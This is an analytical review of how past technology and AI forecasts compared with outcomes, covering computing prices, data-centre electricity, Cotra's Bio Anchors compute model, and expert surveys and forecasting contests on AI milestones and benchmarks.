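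Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in either direction in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the rule predicted, though they had much less data. Their sample probably makes the rule look slightly better than it was, because they left out 13 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper over the full period, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. Experts' forecasts have sometimes been much less accurate than the rule's. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

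So extending a price trend for ten years has been roughly unbiased. Assuming that the trend will also get steeper is another matter, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did that. His curve for the computing power that $1,000 buys bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he forecast a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2009. If graphics chips count, this was about right or a bit low, since cards costing under $400 exceeded two trillion that year. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023, his estimate for a human brain. (Whether that would be enough to simulate a brain is a separate question.)

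Nvidia's top consumer graphics card in 2023 had a list price of $1,599 and could do about 8 × 10¹³ standard operations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, about 1/400 of what Kurzweil expected, for a log error of −8.6. AI programs mostly use less precise arithmetic, which the card does at least twice as fast, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,700 in 2023. Adjusting for both reduces the gap to a factor of about 100.

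Together, the two forecasts implied that computing power per dollar would double every year from 2009 to 2023. Epoch AI's measurements of AI chips show an improvement of about 30% a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years. The tournament's forecast of graphics-chip performance per dollar was also too high, by a factor of three. This error was smaller, and the chip shortage explains much of it.

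### Electricity before the AI boom

Early forecasts of how much electricity computers would use were too high. In 1999 the consultants Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the American grid might be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. They put its share at the time at about 8%. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then added up the equipment's use and got about 2%, or 3% including telephone networks and the manufacture of electronics. Huber and Mills's starting figure was therefore roughly three times too high. Koomey later estimated that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010.

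Sixteen years after the *Forbes* article, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), with three scenarios for the world's data centres. In their expected case, data centres use nearly 3,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030. The best case is about 1,100 TWh and the worst nearly 8,000. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the whole world used 28,600 of them in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris.)

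Eric Masanet and colleagues, in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), found that data centres' electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing they did grew 6.5-fold. This implies that energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. It fell because chips became more efficient, operators ran several jobs on one server instead of leaving many idle, and companies moved their work from small server rooms to very large data centres that use little electricity for cooling.

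Errors in forecasts of electricity use could be so large because electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the energy each unit takes. The amount of computing was growing fast and the energy per unit was shrinking almost as fast, so the change in electricity use depended on a small difference between two large rates. If a forecaster gets the growth of computing exactly right but assumes that energy per unit falls by 10% a year when it falls by 20%, the forecast after eight years is 2.6 times the actual figure.

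### Electricity since the AI boom

The first results from the AI boom don't follow the earlier pattern of overestimating computers' electricity use. In 2025 the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centre electricity use would grow by about 15% a year from 2024, to around 945 TWh in 2030. A year later, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that it had grown by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for total electricity use.

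Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Steady growth of 15% would have given about 477 TWh, so the forecast was slightly too low, with a log error of +0.02. One year is an easy test, because most of the data centres that ran in 2025 were already built or under construction when the IEA made its projection.

The agency's figure for 2025 is an estimate. *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026*, an IANS news story from June 2026, described a different report that put the 2025 total at 447 TWh. The two estimates differ by 8%, more than four times the forecast error, so it is unclear whether the 2025 projection was slightly too low or slightly too high. Unlike earlier projections, it was clearly not wrong by a factor of two or three.

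Efficiency gains have sped up, but demand has sped up more. Enlit, a trade publication reporting the IEA's findings, says that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tasks had stayed the same and used all of that electricity, people would have had to run about fifteen times as many. In fact the tasks changed, since AI agents that work for a long time on one request use far more energy than a short answer does. Still, forecasts of electricity use are very sensitive to assumptions about efficiency. With the same fifteenfold rise in tasks, a fivefold fall in energy per task would have tripled AI's electricity use instead of raising it by half.

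Forecasts are less likely to repeat the largest past errors in the near term because a data centre takes two or three years to build, and the power lines and plants that supply it often take longer. Forecasters can therefore see much of the next few years' demand in construction plans, which was less true of office computers in 1999. The IEA expects these bottlenecks to limit demand in the near term and sees more room for demand to exceed its projection later.

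### What forecasters now expect for 2030

The IEA raised its projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 by only about 6% in nineteen months. The projection was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh in April 2026. It rose to approximately 1,000 TWh in the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That is about double the 2025 level (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

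If the new figure is right, Andrae and Edler's expected case will be about three times too high (a log error of −1.6), and even their best case will be slightly too high. They wrote years before ChatGPT and did not foresee the AI boom, but electricity use has still been lower than they expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2025 the median expert on its LEAP panel expected AI alone to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Superforecasters expected less. The US uses about 4,200 TWh a year, so 7% is around 300 TWh, close to a third of what the IEA projects for all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI.

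That is possible, because the United States has a little under half of the world's data-centre demand. If it keeps that share of a world total of about 1,000 TWh, AI would need to use about two thirds of the American total by 2030 for the panel's 7% to be right. The record since 2024 gives no reason to lower the IEA's projection, but the panel's figure looks more likely to be too high than too low, because it requires both a large total and a very large share for AI.

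## The Bio Anchors report: training compute, spending and software efficiency

Developers can train larger AI models when chips get cheaper, when they spend more on a single training run, and when researchers find methods that get the same result from less computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast all three and combined them into a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was 2050. That date can't be checked yet, but most of the forecasts behind it can. She expected somewhat too much spending on the largest training run of 2025 and far too little progress in software.

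### How the forecast works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called the Bio Anchors report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much computation.

For the first estimate she used the human brain as a reference point. She guessed that a transformative model would perform around 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. That is ten times her figure for the brain. Her formula was:

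training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

Here *F* is the number of operations per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. *H* is the "effective horizon", or how many subjective seconds the model has to run before it gets useful feedback on one example. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked through the numbers in a comment on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). About 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 10¹³ examples, so with a one-second horizon the training takes roughly 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations. (Cotra's own distribution centres on ten times that, which Shah suspects is because she multiplied whole distributions and he multiplied medians.)

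The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one that learns to do research might wait years for it. She therefore split this approach into three horizon ranges and added three other biological anchors. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's guide to the report.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
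|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
| Medium horizon | The same, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Long horizon | The same, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

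The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

For her second estimate, she expected the computation a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years and the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to jump to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these gave an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

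### Five years of compounding

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had summarised the report in 2022, revisited it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). His figures come from Epoch AI via John Crox, who had used them to grade a later model. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and software became three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 10.7-fold a year in *effective compute*, which counts a more efficient method as extra computation.

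Alexander writes that Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but that figure is the measured growth in computation before any software gains. Her own three rates, with software efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, multiply to about 2.5-fold a year. The actual rate of 10.7-fold is only about four times that in any one year, but the gap compounds. Over five years, 2.5-fold growth gives a factor of about 90 and 10.7-fold growth gives about 140,000, which is roughly 1,500 times as much.

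This comparison is partly unfair to Cotra because her two-year doubling time for spending begins in 2025. As Epoch AI explains, she expected spending to grow quickly between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards, while the measurements mostly cover the earlier period. According to Shah's summary, the most expensive run in 2020 had cost between $1 million and $8 million, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant growth of 125 to 1,000 times. The table shows her forecasts scored both ways. The measured growth in the cost of a run is the growth in computation divided by a 1.3-fold yearly gain in computation per dollar.

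| Quantity | Forecast growth, 2020–2025 | Forecast growth, five years from 2025 | Measured growth over five years | Log error, 2020–2025 forecast | Log error, later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 4 times | 4 times | 3.7 times | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Cost of the largest run | 125 to 1,000 times | 5.7 times | 160 times | −2.6 to +0.4 | +4.8 |
| Software efficiency | 4 times | 4 times | 240 times | +5.9 | +5.9 |
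| Effective compute | 2,000 to 16,000 times | 90 times | 140,000 times | +3.1 to +6.1 | +10.6 |

Of the report's forecasts for years that have already passed, only the one for software efficiency was clearly too low. Some estimates put the growth of training compute at four to five times a year, and using them would change the spending figures somewhat, but the error in the software forecast is too large for this to affect the conclusion.

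### Price and spending

Cotra's growth rate for computation per dollar was almost exactly right, but her starting point was too low. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her 2020 figure nearly tenfold. She had based it on an older chip, on rental prices that large companies do not pay, and on the assumption that training uses only a third of a chip's capacity. Her revised figure was still too low. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that chips in 2023 had already passed her revised figure for 2025, which was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Her original rate and starting point imply about 4 × 10¹⁷, for a log error of at least +3.2. At her forecast pace, a one-off tenfold error moves the final date by only about two and a half years, because it doesn't compound.

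Her spending forecast was too high. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost roughly $400 million to train. Compared with her forecast of $1 billion, that is a log error of −1.3, unless someone completed a more expensive run in secret. She had also thought it quite likely that a run costing at least $80 million would finish by the end of 2021, but in mid-2023 the most expensive known run was still under $100 million. By 2022 she had become less confident in the $1 billion forecast because technology shares had slumped.

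Superforecasters, by contrast, guessed too low. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar found that this was already too low by July 2023, and GPT-4.5, released two months after the deadline, cost more than ten times as much to train. Cotra had worked backwards from what companies with $100 billion in cash could afford, whereas many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to the current cost, which some believed was stable at about $10 million. Some also used chip-price data so old that they unknowingly forecast future prices above current ones.

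One method forecast training budgets too high and another forecast them too low, so it is hard to say that experts lean either way. Part of Cotra's error may be about how companies split their spending between final training runs and other computing. She thought that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and that this ratio would fall to between 2 and 10. OpenAI's computing bill for 2024 was about $7 billion, some 17 times the cost of training GPT-4.5. That bill includes serving customers, so it isn't quite comparable to her ratio, but companies were clearly willing to spend billions on AI computing, though not all on one run.

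### Software efficiency

Cotra based her software forecast mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like this one but not yet at a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems at once.

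Cotra's choice of data and her downward adjustment both made the forecast too low. Without the adjustment, the image-recognition trend would have given a 13-fold gain over five years, compared with her forecast of 4-fold and the measured gain of 240-fold. On a log scale, the adjustment accounts for about 30% of the miss and the choice of data for the rest. Alexander explains the data problem with later research, which found that measured software progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

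The measured rate is itself an estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put the halving time for language models at six to eight months, including one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. It compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and it counts improvements made after the main training phase. This measures how much less compute a developer needs to match an existing model, which may differ from the gain at the frontier. If this is the right measure, Cotra's forecast was even further off.

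She had warned readers that she spent less time on software than on any other main component of the model. Most of the report is about how much computation a brain-like system would need. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the same observation about all three growth rates. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist went further and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". He was right that the forecast in a 200-page report could depend on one hasty estimate. But his main criticism, that the model merely restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, looks weaker now that most of the growth has come from spending and software.

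Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised Cotra for treating growth rates as single numbers. She had given the required computation a distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, but assigned a single value to each price or software trend. This made the model overconfident, since it could not represent the possibility that software efficiency was tripling each year.

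### Objections to the anchor

These forecasts concern how fast developers approach the amount of compute the report estimates is needed to train a transformative model. That estimate may also be wrong, and it remains untested because nobody has trained such a model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the approach at the time. He did not trust brains as a guide to machines, and he argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably discover a better one first, making the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such replacement has appeared and that scaling up existing methods has worked much as Cotra assumed. He still credits Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would arrive earlier, because it required only that current methods succeed quickly or that new ones be found.

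A more specific objection comes from David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra knew that a bare comparison with the brain has no date attached. Someone making it in 1980 would have got the same number, as if software hadn't improved in forty years. To tie the estimate to 2020, she adjusted for how much worse human designs are than natural ones. But most of her comparisons were with things like dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves, and Schneider-Joseph points out that these would have given nearly the same adjustment twenty years earlier or later. (She did also compare AI models with animals, judging GPT-3 more sophisticated than a bee.)

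This matters more the faster software improves. If efficiency triples every year and the estimate describes the methods of 2015 or 2025, the requirement is too high or too low by a factor of about 240.

Errors in the growth rate of effective compute change the forecast date more than fairly large errors in the anchor do. Cotra's figures imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ operations and cost a billion dollars. The medium-horizon anchor is 75 million times larger. Ignoring software gains before 2025, effective compute closes that gap in about 20 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year, and in under 8 years if it grows 10.7-fold. If the anchor is a hundred times too high or too low, the date moves by about five years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one.

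Alexander similarly argues that the extreme anchors among the six roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He isn't sure whether this was good design or luck. Judgment played at least some part, because according to Shah's summary, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% on the grounds that it implied transformative AI was already possible or very close, which seemed unlikely when neural networks had few major economic uses. If she had put in a threefold software rate in 2020 and got an answer around 2030, she might have found that implausible too and changed something else.

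### Revised dates

In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The largest reason was that she now required less of a system for it to count as transformative. She had pictured one able to do nearly everything a remote worker or scientist does, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from this new definition rather than from a failed forecast of growth.

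Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model gives a median date of around 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to the superforecasters expecting slower growth in spending, with a doubling every 8.4 years, and a slower fall in chip prices. The superforecasters were even more sceptical about AI overall, so the 2090 date does not represent their own view.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to the Bio Anchors model, in which AI speeds up its own development. Alexander reports that Crox's rerun of it with measured growth rates gives 2030, and he takes this as evidence that the growth rates were the main problem. However, Crox also changed the training requirement. Correcting the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the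 requirement about 5,000-fold and brought his central estimate to 2028, so the growth rates explain about half of the change.

In 2020, Cotra assigned about an 8% probability to transformative AI arriving by 2030. If it does arrive by then, that would be only one bad miss.

### Training compute to 2030

Cotra expected training compute to grow more slowly after 2025, and that slowdown is now the part of her forecast to watch. Her forecast implies 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and her rates for price and spending raise that to about 9 × 10²⁷ in 2030, some 430 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. If compute instead continued to grow 3.6-fold a year from the same starting point, it would reach 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, or about 11,000 times the GPT-4 figure.

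Hardware supply showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. This estimate covers only one supplier over one quarter, and many of those chips will run models for users instead of training them.

Money is the more obvious limit. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.8-fold a year from $400 million in 2025, it reaches about $65 billion in 2030 and passes 1% of American GDP, Cotra's ceiling, in 2031 or 2032. Other computing costs become a problem well before then. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of total computing spending to the cost of its largest run, a company with a $65 billion run would spend more than $1.1 trillion on computing in a year. It could lower the ratio by using more of its chips for one run, but would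 then have fewer for experiments and customers.

Developers may also stop enlarging the first phase of training, traditionally the largest, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better model from that phase, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw better returns in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets feedback. It also expected growth in compute to start slowing around 2029. For these reasons, 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations looks more like a high estimate for 2030 than a central one. Cotra's 9 × 10²⁷ looks low, since it requires growth to have dropped sharply in 2025.

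## Test scores and capability milestones forecast between 2016 and 2022

Cotra forecast the inputs to AI progress, such as chips, money and better methods. Other forecasters predicted what AI systems would be able to do. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach certain milestones, and in a 2021 contest, professional forecasters predicted AI test scores. A 2022 tournament covered AI along with climate technology, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The 2016 dates were too early about as often as they were too late. The later forecasts about language and mathematics were mostly too low, in one case by a factor of four.

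### What researchers expected in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The survey asked when 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, would become "feasible". A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year, even if no lab would choose to try.

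Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Others gave the chance of success by fixed dates, such as ten years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. On that measure, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years.

Levermore (2023) graded the answers in a post for AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, and Scott Alexander graded them the same year in a magazine essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*. Both used the answers from people who had named years. The table gives some of the median dates Alexander reported, along with the answers from a repeat of the survey in 2022.

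| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached, by Alexander's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
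| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), only a little better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to everything. To test for bias, he tried multiplying every forecast waiting time by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every one by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. So the researchers as a group weren't clearly too early or too late. When he shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, the score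 was 0.31, which suggests the researchers had some idea of which tasks were easier.

Alexander also found no overall lean, counting six errors in each direction. (The dates in his table actually give eight late milestones, but three of those were late by a year or less.)

The errors differed by type of task. The six milestones met earlier than forecast were transcribing speech, writing code, answering two kinds of hard question, explaining moves in a game and reconstructing a scene from video. The five still unmet in 2023, after their forecast dates, were three video-game milestones, laundry and telephone banking. In a 2023 review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also noted that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming faster. The common view that experts underestimate AI therefore holds for only some of the capabilities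 in this survey.

The evidence on games is weaker than it looks, however. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players by 2022, but it had not done so. Levermore thinks this is mainly because no major lab seriously tried. Respondents had been told to ignore whether labs would try, so the forecast may not have been wrong. Lack of effort cannot explain milestones that arrived earlier than forecast.

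### How much depends on the grader

Levermore and Alexander disagreed about some of the outcomes. Alexander counted the history essay as achieved, but Levermore did not, because teachers gave ChatGPT's essays low marks in the assessments he found. Levermore at first counted StarCraft as achieved because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players, but he changed his mind because it had not beaten the best players. That change and one in the opposite direction raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

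The forecasts also depend on how an analyst combines the answers. Alexander was impressed that the researchers had predicted that AI would write the history essay in 2023, exactly the year he thought it did. That date is the median from respondents who named years. Grace and colleagues' own figure, which also includes respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, was 9.6 years, or early 2026.

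Analysts disagreed about whether AI had reached the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games, and they combined the 2016 forecasts differently. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted the milestone as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published a program called Agent57. The paper's median forecast date was late 2033, more than 13 years too late. Levermore and Alexander did not accept that AI had reached the milestone, and their median date was 2026, so in 2023 they had no error to report.

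Zhang and colleagues found that, by their stricter standard, AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones by the start of 2022, compared with 3.9 expected. The forecast was too high, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% range for the expected number ran from one to seven. Nine more milestones had a median date of 2026 and were still unmet when Alexander wrote. A new grading would give better evidence of bias than either 2023 grading, because in 2023 those nine could not yet count as late.

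### How the answers moved in later surveys

In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues put similar questions to 296 researchers. Of 18 milestones also in the 2016 survey, 13 now had earlier dates, even though the new question was stricter, requiring a lab to make the achievement public as well as reach it. The date for a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The median date for the Atari milestone, 2024, was still too late, as Agent57 appeared about five months after the researchers answered.

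AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came later, and he concluded that these researchers had done much worse than those surveyed in 2016. But no milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023.

How early the nine milestones came is better evidence. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, including poker, which AI had won in 2019 and the median respondent expected in 2027. An error like that comes from not knowing what AI could already do, or from assuming that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. The second explanation doesn't work for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about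 three months after the survey closed, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people without a detailed model of a problem pick a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty, and pick about the same number whenever someone asks. If they always gave the same number, every forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, and if they had kept to their original forecasts, none would have moved. The median shift was three years. On this account, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because "five to ten years" was about right for language tasks in 2016 but far too long in 2022. It would also explain why the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with what happened (0.1 to 0.2).

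The third AI Impacts survey took place in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forecast dates for 21 of 32 milestones had moved earlier in a single year, and that the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. However, 15 of the 18 milestones it compared with 2016 had later dates than researchers gave then. Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in 2019. They combined answers differently, which may explain part of the conflict, since their method changed the 2016 date for the Atari milestone by about eight years.

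The surveys also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put a 50% chance on this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether a model could recognise actions in short videos and whether it could classify images altered to fool it.

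| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Robustness to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise 5.8 points in a year, from 6.9% when the contest opened, but it rose 43.4 points, about seven and a half times as much. They expected the MMLU score to rise about 13 points from 44%, and it rose 23.5. The Metaculus tournament's short-range benchmark forecasts from about the same time were also too low, but often by only a point or two.

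Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose result Google published on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. This makes the one-year figure an unreliable measure of bias, but the forecasters' predictions for later years show that they underestimated progress regardless of the exact deadline. They had expected the best score to pass 50% around June 2025, and it did so three years sooner.

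The forecasters had some reason for caution. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need new methods. Cotra quotes this as a sign that the benchmark's creators, too, expected it to last. Steinhardt had found even the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. No other machine-learning researchers are known to have recorded a forecast, so the claim that the field as a whole would have done worse depends on his impression.

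But a good forecaster could have allowed for a jump. Very few models had been tested on MATH by mid-2021, and scores on a new benchmark sometimes rise fast once researchers work on it. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of language models, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who knew this might still have guessed 13%, but they should have given a higher probability to a score near 50%.

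Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. The limit can't explain the whole error on MATH, however. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, which used software without that limit. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

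### The one question about robustness

Forecasters in the contest overestimated progress on only one benchmark, the one most closely related to safety. It tests robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change or when someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker slightly changes the pixels in images of ordinary things, such as cats and trucks, to make the model misidentify them, though a person would still recognize them. The score is the share of altered images that the model still classifies correctly. In June 2022 the best model scored about two-thirds.

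One question is not enough evidence to conclude that experts expect too little progress in capabilities and too much in safety. An unbiased forecaster is too high about half the time, and this miss was under four points, with a result that forecasters had considered possible. The MATH result also shows how much a single year's score can depend on when one group publishes. If a better defence against such attacks had come out in June 2022, all four forecasts might have been too low.

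The test is also narrow. It measures whether small image classifiers resist one kind of attack, which may have little to do with whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests or an AI agent follows its instructions. At most, the result is a reason to ask more questions of this kind.

### Better forecasts in 2022 and 2023

After the first results came in, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. His forecast was therefore slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd had made similar predictions, which Steinhardt judged a little better than his own.

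He based his MATH forecast partly on past trends and partly on a list of ways models might improve, such as larger size, more training on mathematical text and better prompting, with an estimate of how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that the next record-holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva, and it did.

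Hypermind's forecasters became more accurate on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. In July 2022 their median forecast for the top MMLU score in June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites these contests as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated benchmark progress. That is fair for MATH and MMLU in the first year. In the second year it is true only of Hypermind, and the review rates Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated. People who had just seen a large underestimate and were willing to write down their reasoning mostly corrected for it within a year. According to Epoch AI, test-score forecasts for 2025 were also mostly accurate.

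### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, made forecasts, debated them and could then revise them. Most of the 172 questions concerned the distant future, but 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

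The four AI questions were about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
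| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' MATH forecasts were too low partly because they had missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, when Minerva had reached or was just about to reach 50%. They raised their forecasts after discussion with the experts, but not by enough. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%.

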